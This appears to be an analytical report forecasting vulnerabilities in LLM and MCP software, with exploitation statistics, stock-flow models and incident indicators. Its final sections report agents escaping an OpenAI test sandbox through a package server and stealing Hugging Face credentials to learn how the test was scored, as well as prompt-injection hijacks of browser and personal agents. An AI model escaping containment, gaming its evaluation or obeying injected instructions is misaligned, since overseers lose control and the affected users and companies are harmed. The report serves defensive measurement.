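Lbath and colleagues report two results about how quickly flaws are attacked that seem to conflict. The security company Mandiant found that the mean time from a patch to the first observed attack fell from 63 days for 2018–2019 to 5 days for 2023 and about −7 days for 2025, meaning that the average first attack in 2025 came before the patch. But the median time from CVE record to KEV listing, which Lbath and colleagues measured themselves, stayed between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026.

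Both can be true of the same flaws. The table uses five invented flaws and assumes that each flaw's patch and CVE record appear on the same day.

| Flaw | First attack, days after patch | KEV listing, days after record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −60 | 0 |
| 2 | −5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 26 | 30 |
| Mean | −7 | 8.2 |
| Median | 1 | 3 |

The mean depends heavily on flaws that attackers used long before the patch. If the first attack on flaw 1 had come 10 days after the patch instead of 60 days before it, the mean would rise from −7 to 7, while the median would rise only from 1 to 3. Such flaws are common in Google's data. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available, counted 90 zero-days in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 (Paganini, 2026, *Google GTIG*).

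The choice of end point also matters, because the date a flaw is listed as exploited is not the date it was attacked. VulnCheck (2026) added exploited flaws in Metabase and Adobe ColdFusion to its list five days before CISA listed them.

Which flaws are counted has an even larger effect. Lbath and colleagues included only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the record. This cutoff gives flaws from every year the same time to reach CISA's catalogue, but it excludes all those listed later. VulnCheck includes these slower cases, and its median time from CVE publication to exploitation was 120 days in 2025 and 80 in the first half of 2026.

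A breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows how much selection matters:

| Time from CVE publication to evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication | 256 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 | 156 |
| More than a year | 320 | 148 |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

In the 2026 column, half of the 495 flaws, or about 248, had evidence of exploitation within 80 days. The median of those 248 alone would be the 124th. The first 116 had evidence by the day of publication, so the 124th would be the eighth of the 75 in the next row. If those 75 were spread evenly over the month, the eighth would fall on about day 4. A cutoff near 90 days would therefore lower VulnCheck's median from 80 days to about 4, which agrees with Lbath and colleagues' median.

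The breakdown also explains most of the fall from 120 to 80 days. The share of flaws exploited within 31 days hardly changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but the share more than a year old fell from 36% to 30%. This could mean attackers are moving on from old flaws, or that VulnCheck added fewer old cases to its list.

There is good evidence that attackers often exploit flaws before a patch exists, but little evidence so far that they have become faster at exploiting them after disclosure. They may still become faster. Lbath and colleagues describe demonstrations in which AI models built exploits from public patches within hours, and Google's analysts attribute the rise in exploitation in 2026 to rapid use of disclosed flaws, not to a surge in zero-days.

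### Attacks on latent flaws

Zero-day attacks also show that some latent flaws are already in use. The average of 312 days of use before disclosure, from Bilge and Dumitraş's study of 11 million computers, gives a rough estimate of how many such flaws attackers are using at any time:

flaws in secret use = new ones per year × average years in secret use

Using Google's count of 90 zero-days a year, the estimate is 90 × 312 / 365 ≈ 77 flaws. This mixes old and new data, and Google counts attacks before a patch, not before disclosure. It also leaves out flaws that attackers exploit undetected. Still, 77 would be a tiny fraction of the latent flaws in all software.

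Attackers can keep a flaw secret for a long time if few other people find it. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, about 5% would be rediscovered in 312 days, and half would still be secret after almost 12 years.

Searching for flaws with AI may have made both figures obsolete, because many people can now run similar models on the same code. Three parties reported the same PHP flaw in October 2026, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people who find a bug with an LLM to treat it as already public. Google has also identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI.

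These cases don't give a new rediscovery rate, so a forecaster has to test several. The chance that somebody else finds a flaw during a 90-day disclosure period is 1.4% at a rate of 5.7% a year, and 16% at 50% a year. More rediscovery would expose flaws that attackers already hold, but it would also help attackers find flaws that vendors are still fixing. The 312 days could therefore shrink while the number of zero-day attacks grows.

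So far, flaws found by AI don't seem unusually likely to be exploited after disclosure. Garrity found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% for all software. These flaws could be in any kind of product, so they are weak evidence about LLM features.

### LLM software in the KEV catalogue

The catalogue contains LLM software. Langflow, a tool for building agents and workflows, had six entries by 27 August 2026, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different models, has at least two. MLflow is a broader tool for managing machine learning models. The table gives examples from Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), GajShield's *CISA Adds Exploited Langflow and Trend Micro Apex One Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026), Vulners' *LiteLLM Flaw CVE-2026-42271 Exploited in the Wild, Chains to Unauthenticated RCE*, ThaiCERT's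 *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026), thenote.app's *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* and eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

| Product | CVE number | Added to KEV | Type of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | CVE-2025-3248 | 5 May 2025 | Runs code without a login |
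| Langflow | CVE-2025-34291 | 21 May 2026 | Fails to check where a request comes from |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42271 | Early June 2026 | Runs an attacker's commands |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 | Runs code without a login |
| MLflow | CVE-2026-64849 | August 2026 | Sends requests to addresses an attacker chooses |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-59822 | 2 September 2026 | Accepts a made-up access token |

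The first Langflow record appeared on 7 April 2025, 28 days before its listing. The second has a 2025 number, which suggests a gap of more than four months, though issuers can reserve a number well before they publish the record. These delays vary too much to support a separate estimate of how quickly flaws in LLM software are listed.

As described, all six are LLM-ecosystem flaws, because none of the attacks requires a model to do anything. The consequences can still involve LLM features. For example, the made-up token in LiteLLM could give an attacker an MCP session and possibly access to its tools.

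VulnCheck's longer list names exploited flaws in Ollama, Dify, n8n, OpenClaw and other AI products. It includes two Langflow flaws that CISA hadn't listed, which attackers used to steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. CrowdSec found another, and saw 275 internet addresses send requests targeting it between 19 and 31 August 2026. CrowdSec had been looking for such requests since 3 August, so the first attempt it saw may have been close to the start of the attacks.

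### Attacks that leave no CVE record

The catalogue can miss an attack on an LLM feature. Suppose Bob's email makes Alice's assistant send him her documents, and the company running the assistant changes a filter on its own servers that night. Disclosure is often optional then, so the flaw may not get a CVE number, and CISA can't list it without one.

The evidence is also easy to miss. The company's logs would record an assistant using its normal permissions to send an email from Alice's account. To recognise an attack, somebody would have to connect that email with the text of Bob's message. Even then, the vendor may regard the event as a model's mistake, or it may have no complete fix, in which case the flaw would not meet CISA's third condition.

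Flaws in software that customers run themselves are more likely to get a record. *Langflow* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes CVE-2026-110193, which IBM disclosed on 28 October 2026. A user with few permissions could get Langflow's built-in assistant to write and submit code containing operating system commands. This LLM-in-the-loop flaw has a record because operators had to install version 1.13.0 to be safe.

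If the KEV catalogue listed no LLM-in-the-loop flaws, that would therefore be weak evidence that attackers ignore them. The phishing emails Barracuda found show that some attackers are already trying to exploit such flaws.

### An attack rate per open flaw

For a forecast, the analyst needs a rate that accounts for time:

monthly attack rate = newly attacked flaws / (open flaws × months each was open)

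The low value uses Google's count for all software. A flaw disclosed at a random time in 2025 had six months of the year left on average, so the rate is 127 / (48,196 × 6) ≈ 0.04% a month.

The middle value is based on AI software in the first half of 2026. The 1,418 flaws from 2025 could have been open for all six months, and the 988 from 2026 for three months on average. The 2026 count includes flaws found with the "openclaw" keyword because VulnCheck's list includes that product. The monthly rate is 28 / (1,418 × 6 + 988 × 3) ≈ 0.24%, or about 0.25%. As a check, Zafran's figures for 2025 give 13 / (1,418 × 6) ≈ 0.15%.

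For the high value, we assume that all 28 attacked flaws were among the 988 from 2026, which gives a rate of 28 / (988 × 3) ≈ 0.9%, or about 1%.

The table applies these rates to 500 disclosed flaws that remain open in LLM software:

| Value | Monthly rate | Newly attacked flaws per month | Chance of at least one in a month | Chance that a given flaw is attacked within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
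| Low | 0.04% | 0.2 | 18% | 0.5% |
| Middle | 0.25% | 1.25 | 71% | 3% |
| High | 1% | 5 | 99% | 11% |

All three calculations treat every disclosed flaw as open throughout the period. If users had installed fixes for half of them, the rate per open flaw would be up to twice as high. Undetected attacks would raise it further.

The risk of exploitation also depends on a flaw's age, which a constant rate ignores. In VulnCheck's 2026 data, 75 flaws were first exploited 1 to 31 days after publication, compared with about 14 in each later month of the first year. The risk in the first month is therefore roughly five times as high, or a little less because newer groups of flaws are larger. If 50 of the 500 flaws are less than a month old, the middle value becomes about 0.9% a month for those 50 and 0.18% for the other 450, while the expected total stays at 1.25 a month.

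These rates apply only to disclosed flaws. Multiplying them by an estimate of latent flaws would greatly overestimate attacks, since attackers don't know about most latent flaws. The counts behind the rates already include some flaws that were attacked before disclosure, so adding zero-days separately would count those flaws twice. For hosted LLM features without CVE records, there is no comparable public count of attacked flaws. A forecaster could borrow the middle rate and also try the low and high ones, but checking whether the middle rate is close would require the vendors' incident records.

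## Combining the estimates into a forecast

A forecast can treat the vulnerability burden as three stocks: latent flaws (L), known unfixed flaws (K) and uninstalled fixes (U). Each month, some flaws move from one stock to the next:

reports = d × L

fixes = f × K or c, whichever is smaller

installations = s × U

The stocks at the end of the month are then:

new L = L + i − reports + r × fixes

new K = K + reports − fixes

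new U = U + (1 − r) × fixes − installations

The number of flaws introduced is i, and d, f and s are the shares found, fixed and installed each month. The reopening rate is r, and flaws with failed fixes return to the latent stock. When the three equations are added as a check, the burden rises by i and falls by the number of installations, as in the small example at the start.

The fixing capacity, c, is the largest number of fixes maintainers can release in a month. It matters because AI can increase the number of reports much faster than projects can recruit maintainers. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is moving from searching for flaws to judging, prioritising and repairing them. For a single vendor, an analyst can estimate c from a period when the backlog kept growing while monthly fixes stayed level.

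### Steady levels

If i stays constant, each stock eventually settles where inflow equals outflow. Without reopened fixes, this gives:

i = d × L, so L = i/d

i = f × K, so K = i/f

i = s × U, so U = i/s

The formula for K holds only if i is below c. If i is above c, K keeps growing, and if the two are equal, K can settle at a higher level. Reopened fixes raise L to i / (d × (1 − r)) and K to i / (f × (1 − r)), where r is the reopening rate. If r is 10%, both are about 11% higher.

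If introductions instead grow by a share g each month, suppose that L grows at the same rate, so that L = a × i for some constant a. Next month's L is then a × i × (1 + g). The first stock equation gives it as a × i × (1 − d) + i. Setting these equal and cancelling i gives:

a × (d + g) = 1, so L = i / (d + g)

With i = 100, d = 0.1 and g = 0.05, L is 667, compared with 1,000 if introductions stay constant. The growing case has fewer latent flaws for the same i because more of its software is new, so fewer old flaws have accumulated. But L grows 5% a month, doubling about every 14 months.

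### What happens when people find flaws twice as fast

Suppose that each month developers introduce 100 flaws, people find 10% of latent flaws, and maintainers fix 50% of known flaws, up to a capacity of 120. Users install 50% of available fixes each month, and no fix fails. The steady levels are L = 1,000, K = 200 and U = 200. Better AI tools then double the share of latent flaws found each month to 20%.

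| Month | Reports | Fixes | L | K | U | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 900 | 300 | 200 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 180 | 120 | 820 | 360 | 220 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 151 | 120 | 705 | 435 | 235 | 1,375 |
| 8 | 121 | 120 | 584 | 476 | 240 | 1,300 |
| 12 | 109 | 120 | 534 | 446 | 240 | 1,220 |
| 18 | 102 | 120 | 509 | 351 | 240 | 1,100 |
| 24 | 101 | 120 | 502 | 238 | 240 | 980 |
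| 36 | 100 | 100 | 500 | 200 | 200 | 900 |

Reports exceed capacity for eight months, and K peaks at 476. By then the burden has fallen by 7%, but the number of flaws that are publicly or privately known and still open on users' systems (K + U) has risen from 400 to 716. If attackers use such flaws at the middle rate estimated earlier, 0.25% a month, the number of newly attacked flaws rises from 1.0 to 1.8 a month.

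Reports also return to 100 a month, although the stock of latent flaws has halved. In the long run, the number of reports depends on how many flaws developers introduce, regardless of the share found.

Faster searching moves 500 extra flaws out of the latent stock, and maintainers can fix 20 more a month than developers introduce, so clearing this backlog takes about 500 / 20 = 25 months. With a capacity of 110 fixes a month, it would take about 50 months. With a capacity of 100, the backlog would never clear, K would settle at 700, and the 500 flaws would have moved permanently from latent to known.

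### When the backlog does not clear

Either of two changes to the example stops the known flaws from returning to 200. In one, introductions start at 100 and grow by 5% a month. In the other, introductions stay constant, but maintainers never fix 10% of newly reported flaws. These flaws use no fixing capacity and enter a separate stock that only grows.

| Month | K, original example | L, growing introductions | K, growing introductions | Known unfixed, 10% never fixed |
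|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 6 | 469 | 693 | 487 | 469 |
| 12 | 446 | 760 | 612 | 446 |
| 24 | 238 | 1,293 | 1,497 | 471 |
| 36 | 200 | 2,317 | 4,167 | 590 |

When introductions grow, L falls for seven months and then rises. Reports never drop below 137 a month, so maintainers who can handle 120 never catch up. Faster searching only makes the overload start sooner, since reports would still have passed 120 in month 11 if people had kept finding 10% a month.

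The never-fixed flaws don't change the total in the first year, because maintainers are working at full capacity with or without them. The total reaches a low of 406 in month 16 and then rises by about 10 a month, so running the model for only 12 months would not show the effect of these flaws.

### Which input matters most

The next table returns to the original steady levels and shows the effect of halving or doubling one input at a time. Without any change, the burden would stay at 1,400.

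| Input | Burden after 12 months if halved | Burden after 12 months if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws introduced (i) | 920 | 2,460 |
| Share found (d) | 1,730 | 1,220 |
| Fixing capacity (c) | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| Share fixed (f) | 1,590 | 1,300 |
| Share installed (s) | 1,590 | 1,300 |

Introductions matter most. Doubling them also pushes i above capacity, so the burden would keep rising indefinitely.

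Testing one input at a time can hide combined effects. Doubling maintainers' capacity alone does nothing here, because they aren't using all of it. Doubling the share found alone lowers the burden to 1,220, but doubling both lowers it to about 990. A company that buys AI search tools would therefore get much more from them if it also paid for people to handle the findings.

### Published models

The closest published model is by Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*. It has a latent stock that developers keep refilling, a backlog with limited fixing capacity, and a factor k by which AI speeds up discovery. In the short run, the backlog grows if k exceeds:

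critical k = fixing capacity / current reports

In the example above, this ratio is 120 / 100 = 1.2, so doubling the share found produces more reports than the maintainers can handle. A backlog eventually clears if average reports stay below capacity over the long run, as they do in the example.

Faghani also models how an attack spreads between connected systems in a company, and how overload makes staff worse at picking out the urgent flaws. The model has no stock of uninstalled fixes, and Faghani ran it on 260 simulated systems without fitting it to data. In the results for a network dominated by a few hubs, at k = 8, the weighted share of compromised systems was 0.657 with doubled fixing capacity and 0.828 when the network was divided into segments. The abstract's conclusion that segmentation can limit the spread of an attack better than faster fixing in such networks therefore needs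 care.

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat each flaw as a job in a queue. Flaws arrive at random, defenders take a random time to discover each one, and a single server fixes them in order. If flaws arrive at rate γ, defenders discover each at rate δ and can fix μ in total, then:

average life of a flaw = 1/δ + 1/(μ − γ)

The second term rises steeply as arrivals approach capacity. With 100 arrivals a month, the average time from discovery to fix is 0.05 months if maintainers can fix 120 a month, but one month if they can fix 101. The stock equations don't capture this effect because they leave out random bunching of reports.

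The paper also shows that the best way to split a fixed budget δ + μ is to make δ equal to μ − γ. With two new flaws a month (γ = 2) and a budget of 6, the best split is δ = 2 and μ = 4, and a flaw lasts one month on average. Moving one unit from discovery to fixing would raise the average to 1.33 months. This assumes that a unit of either rate costs the same, which a real organisation would have to check.

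Unlike the stock model, this model includes a growing group of attackers for each flaw. In one version, the expected number of attacks becomes infinite if attackers multiply faster than either δ or μ − γ. A forecaster shouldn't read that result literally, because it assumes the number of attackers can grow exponentially without limit. The other version lets attackers lose interest over time.

Neither model uses measured data. In *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026) did fit a queue to real records from open-source projects and a logistics company's security tickets. They divided each history into periods with different workloads, then estimated how many people were working in each period and their total capacity. They report 91 to 96% accuracy. Their queue covers only reported flaws, so it can supply c for the stock model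 but can't estimate L.

### A twelve-month forecast for open-source MCP servers

The forecast covers the public code repositories behind servers in the official MCP registry. It starts on 22 August 2026, the date of Afsar's second count, and ends in August 2027. Each distinct flaw counts once, however many people have installed the server.

We can estimate the size of this population by converting registry entries to repositories, using data from *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026). Kraishan took 21,643 registry entries in August 2026 and obtained source code from 13,051 repositories, or 0.60 per entry. At that ratio, Afsar's 24,135 entries correspond to about 14,600 repositories, and the net gain of 5,850 entries a month corresponds to about 3,500 repositories a month.

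An earlier series suggests holding that monthly number constant. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) recorded growth from 3,510 servers on 30 April to 18,966 on 28 July, or about 174 a day. Afsar's counts give 195 a day for mid-July to late August. Daily growth hardly changed between April and August, even though the registry grew almost sevenfold.

The number of flaws per repository is much less certain:

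| Evidence | Flaws or affected servers, per server or repository |
|---|---|
| Flaws confirmed by triggering them, in 39,884 repositories | 0.003 |
| Vulnerable servers in 67,057 entries from six registries | 0.012 |
| Trend Micro's estimate for repositories | 0.031 to 0.086 |
| Servers with general vulnerabilities, in a study of 1,899 | 0.072 |
| Kraishan's estimate for high-severity weaknesses | 0.076 |
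| Padilla's hand-checked flaws in internet-facing servers | 0.16 |

The lowest figure, 0.003, comes from *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which found 106 previously unknown flaws. It is a minimum because they searched for only three types of flaw and counted a flaw only after an AI agent had triggered it. Their tool missed 10 of 130 servers with known flaws, but it had originally found 67 of those 130 itself. If it detected all 67 again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or 16%.

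Kraishan's 0.076, by contrast, may be too high. The scanner looked for suspicious patterns in code, and Kraishan reduced each result by the share of false alarms in a hand-checked sample. Most of the remaining findings are servers that accept network connections without a login, and some of these may be harmless, for example because a firewall protects them.

The forecast uses the following inputs:

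| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New repositories per month | 1,800 | 3,500 | 5,000 | Middle calculated from counts; low and high assumed |
| Flaws per repository | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.16 | Low and high measured; middle assumed |
| Extra flaws from updates, relative to those in new repositories | 0% | 25% | 50% | Assumed |
| Share found per month | 1% | 3% | 10% | Assumed |
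| Share fixed per month | 15% | 37% | 50% | Middle estimated from MCP flaws; low and high assumed |
| Share never fixed | 3% | 10% | 20% | Assumed |
| Reopening rate | 4% | 10% | 23% | Measured, from 41 fixes |
| Share installed per month | 10% | 40% | 55% | Middle and high measured in other software, assumed here; low assumed |
| Share of flaws that leave use with their server each month | 0% | 3% | 8% | Assumed |

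Some evidence supports the estimate of the share of latent flaws found each month. If there are 0.02 flaws per repository, the code that Sun and colleagues searched would contain about 800 flaws, of which they found 13%. They also list 63 servers with flaws that other people had disclosed since the start of 2025, or about four a month. Two similar searches a year plus four ordinary reports a month would find about 2.7% of latent flaws a month.

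This forecast does not treat the capacity to fix flaws as a common pool, because the reports go to thousands of separate maintainers. If one project is overwhelmed, another can't fix its flaws. The low value for the share of flaws fixed represents maintainers being overloaded.

The starting stocks are 292 latent flaws (14,600 × 0.02), 20 known unfixed flaws and 15 uninstalled fixes. The last two are assumed, roughly at the levels that the middle inputs would maintain. With all inputs at their middle values, the model gives:

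| Month | Latent | Known unfixed | Uninstalled fixes | Burden | Reports so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 292 | 20 | 15 | 327 | – |
| 3 | 492 | 28 | 16 | 536 | 33 |
| 6 | 658 | 43 | 21 | 722 | 82 |
| 9 | 798 | 59 | 29 | 886 | 146 |
| 12 | 915 | 74 | 37 | 1,026 | 221 |

The burden roughly triples because developers add about 88 flaws a month, while people report only 9 in the first month and 26 in the last. An average of 67 known flaws are open during the year. Attackers would start using about two of them at the middle attack rate, 0.3 at the low rate, and 8 at the high rate.

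### From a range for each input to an interval

The forecast burden is about 40 when all nine inputs are set to the values that give the lowest burden, and about 17,000 when they are set to the values that give the highest. That range is too wide for a 90% interval because all nine inputs are very unlikely to be extreme in the same direction.

A better method is to draw a value for each input from a distribution, simulate 12 months with the model, and repeat this perhaps 10,000 times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results give a 90% interval. Lognormal distributions suit the number of new repositories and the number of flaws in each, because these can't be negative and the estimates of them may be wrong by a large factor. A beta distribution suits the shares because it keeps them between 0 and 1.

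A hand calculation gives a reasonable approximation. Treat each low and high value as the ends of a 90% interval, and calculate the burden at both while the other inputs stay at their middle values. Then:

spread from one input = ln(higher burden / lower burden) / 3.29

total spread = √(sum of the squared spreads)

The 3.29 is the width of a 90% interval in standard deviations.

| Input | Burden at its two ends | Spread |
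|---|---|---|
| Flaws per repository | 150 and 8,200 | 1.21 |
| New repositories | 610 and 1,390 | 0.25 |
| Flaws that leave use | 750 and 1,250 | 0.15 |
| Extra flaws from updates | 860 and 1,200 | 0.10 |
| Share found | 900 and 1,070 | 0.05 |
| Each of the others | | Below 0.03 |

The total spread is 1.25, so the interval extends from the middle value by a factor of e^(1.645 × 1.25) ≈ 7.8 in each direction. The forecast for August 2027 is therefore:

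- Low: 130 flaws
- Middle: 1,030 flaws
- High: 8,000 flaws

Low and high are the ends of an approximate 90% interval. The interval depends on assumed values as well as measured ones, so it is a judgement about uncertainty.

Uncertainty about the number of flaws per repository accounts for about 94% of the squared spread. If a careful audit narrowed that number to between 0.01 and 0.04, the interval would shrink to roughly 430 to 2,450. Better data on how quickly maintainers fix flaws would barely change the interval.

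Over a year, the share of vulnerabilities found affects the number of reports much more than the burden. Raising it from 1% to 10% increases reports from about 80 to 580 but cuts the burden by only 16%.

### Allowing for correlated inputs

The calculation above treats the inputs as independent, but the number of flaws per repository and the rate at which people find them are related. People have reported only a limited number of MCP flaws, so the more flaws each repository has, the smaller the share people must have found. Sampling the two inputs independently would sometimes combine many flaws with fast discovery and predict far more reports than anyone has seen.

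To include the link, the analyst can draw two independent standard normal values, z₁ and z₂. The first sets the flaws per repository, and the second contributes to the share found:

z for the share found = ρ × z₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × z₂

The correlation between the inputs, ρ, is negative here. The 90% interval for the year's reports is about 23 to 2,100 if the inputs are independent, and narrows to about 55 to 880 with an assumed ρ of −0.8. The interval for the burden hardly changes, because the share found has little effect on it.

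Other links between the inputs can widen the forecast interval. Poorly maintained projects may have more flaws and fix them more slowly, and a better AI model may speed up both the search for flaws and the writing of new servers. An analyst without data on these links should run the forecast with several assumed correlations.

### Updating the forecast each quarter

Every three months, the analyst should replace the starting stocks with new counts, add the latest registry total, and compare the reports with the prediction. The middle-case forecast is 33 reports by 22 November 2026.

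The comparison can also be used to give more weight to the sampled runs that came closer to the observed count. Suppose three groups of runs predict 10, 33 and 100 reports, with starting weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the observed count is 60. If a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of about 1.6 (a spread of 0.5 in the logarithm), the new weights are close to 0%, 62% and 38%. A rule that allowed only for chance variation would produce overconfident weights, because one research team's sweep can add a hundred reports at once.

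An analyst can't tell how many flaws exist from report counts alone, because runs with many flaws and slow searching can produce the same count as runs with few flaws and fast searching. To tell them apart, the analyst needs to audit a new random sample of repositories every quarter, using the same method each time.

*MCP-Eco* (2026) could help with the other inputs. It is a public dataset that links MCP servers to their development records and to the projects whose settings refer to them. It could show which flawed servers other projects have chosen and whether anyone still maintains those servers. However, a server can appear in a project's settings without anyone running it, and some of the dataset's links may be wrong.

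The analyst should save each quarter's forecast before updating it, and later score the intervals with the method used for the CVE forecasts.

### How the model can fail

The equations apply the same shares to every flaw, but some projects attract researchers and others attract none. Suppose the flaws fall into two equal groups, and each month people find 19% of the remaining flaws in one group and 1% in the other. After a year, 48% of the original flaws would be left, whereas applying the average rate of 10% to every flaw would give 28%.

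Bharti measured a similar error in the registry. On the median day, 1.47% of servers changed their entries. Compounded over 30 days, that rate predicts that 36% would change, but only 12% did, because the most active 5% of servers made 61% of the changes. Grouping flaws by the type of project they are in, such as popular or neglected, reduces this error.

Shared flaws don't fit the equations either, because the equations treat each repair as separate. One fix in a software development kit can remove a flaw from thousands of servers once their developers update. Copied code is harder to repair because every copy needs its own fix, and Afsar cites a study of 7,508 MCP repositories that found widespread copying. Analysts should model large shared flaws separately, with their own stocks of uninstalled fixes.

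Silent fixes in hosted services remove flaws from the latent stock without any report. If the analyst uses only public reports to estimate the share of flaws found, the forecast for L will be too high. Faghani's model allows for flaws that disappear in this way, but the operators would have to supply the number. The problem is growing, because entries offering only a hosted server rose from 42.6% to 49.7% of the registry in the 39 days between Afsar's counts.

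Abandoned projects make the burden look smaller than it is. Of the 17,190 registry entries with a usable GitHub address, 2,548 (15%) led to repositories that no longer existed. A scan of source code misses any flaws in those projects, but copies already on users' computers still contain them. Internet scans have a similar weakness. Nine servers that Padilla had rated critical were gone or repaired three days later, and the scan couldn't distinguish between the two.

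Servers can also change without the protocol alerting the programs that already use them. Kraishan found 370 servers that had kept their registry name but redirected their hosted address to a different host. The software at the new address may have different flaws, which a count of new servers would miss.

A new language model that follows injected instructions more readily could affect many servers at once. The monthly equations can't predict such a jump, but an analyst can add a scenario in which many LLM-in-the-loop flaws become exploitable in the same month.

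## Choosing and testing leading indicators of serious agent incidents

To get early warning of a serious agent-mediated incident, a company or government needs a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before the incident happens. An incident is agent-mediated if it causes harm and an AI agent's actions were a necessary step. A forecast of the vulnerability burden doesn't show whether such incidents are becoming more likely. Several indicators are plausible, but nobody appears to have tested any of them against a record of incidents.

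### Three routes to an incident

In a hijack, an outsider takes control of an agent in someone else's product, such as an email assistant. In an AI-run attack, attackers use their own agent to break into systems. In an overreach, an agent goes beyond its task without an attacker telling it to.

The vulnerability burden is most useful for predicting hijacks, which usually exploit a flaw in an LLM feature. Conventional flaws can also contribute, because their effects can reach the model's input, as they did in most cases Ji and colleagues tested. In 15 other cases, the effect reached a tool's output, but the software around the model removed or converted it before it reached the model. That software therefore affects how many conventional flaws could help a hijacker.

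AI-run attacks can exploit flaws in any software, so the vulnerability burden in LLM features is a weak indicator of them. Some don't need a recorded flaw. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a campaign in which agents used misconfigured systems, exposed administration pages and weak passwords, and no single CVE entry accounted for the break-ins.

Whether an agent overreaches depends mainly on the model, the task and the restrictions around it. Flaws in other software then determine how far the agent gets. The vulnerability burden is therefore a better guide to how bad an overreach incident could be than to how often one will happen.

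### A severity threshold that outsiders can check

Counts of incidents depend on what qualifies as harm. The OECD's public monitor separates AI incidents from hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is the monitor's entry on the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The entry mentions unauthorised access at Hugging Face and another company but states that no direct harm had occurred, although Hugging Face had reported stolen credentials two weeks earlier. An analyst who relied on that entry and counted only cases of direct harm would leave out one of the best-documented cases of the year.

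A better threshold uses facts that usually appear in public statements. For example, an analyst could call an incident serious if at least one of these happened:

- An agent gained administrator control of a system without its owner's consent.
- An agent exposed passwords, access keys or the personal records of at least 100 people.
- A public service was down for at least 24 hours.
- Somebody was injured, or lost at least $1 million.

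The confirmation should come from the affected party, the agent's operator, a public authority, or an investigator who publishes the evidence. The analyst should date the incident to the day it first met one of the conditions. The numbers in the list are arbitrary, but changing them partway through would create a false trend.

### Recent cases

The clearest recent hijack of an agent was a laboratory demonstration by the security firm NebuSec on 20 November 2026. The target was Muse, a personal agent from Meta that works through a user's online accounts and can make purchases. NebuSec showed that a malicious web page could extract a user's private conversations from Muse without any approval prompt. According to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026), the researchers then took full control of the user's cloud machine, including the store of passwords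 for connected accounts. They didn't reach other users' machines. NebuSec said that Muse's team had fixed the flaws before publication, but Meta has not publicly confirmed this. The date of the report to Meta is not public, so the time from report to disclosure is unknown.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a different kind of hijack, which Manifold Security demonstrated in July. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, starts a task when the user clicks, and another browser extension could forge that click to make the assistant read the user's email and documents. Neither demonstration harmed real users, so neither counts as an incident.

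*Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an AI-run attack on real targets that exploited MONAI Label, an open-source server for labelling medical scans. Suspected China-linked attackers gave their agents a list of university addresses and the goal of gaining control. The agents found a previously unknown flaw and used it to write files to a server in about 11 minutes. In a later session, they gained administrator control of one university server.

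The activity began on 8 September, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026). Amazon discovered it two days later because the attackers had left their control panel open on the internet, but did not publish its report until the week of 20 November. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 23 November. The flaw would not belong in either the narrow or the broad series of LLM flaws, because it is a conventional mistake in imaging software.

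The attack on Hugging Face was an overreach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit vulnerable software. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they found a way to leave messages on an internal package server and used flaws in that server to reach the internet. On 11 July, they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers and taking credentials from them.

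METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some of its internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. Hugging Face didn't yet know who ran the agents, so an analyst would probably have recorded an AI-run attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, which changed the classification to overreach. Incident records therefore need a field for the route that the analyst can revise.

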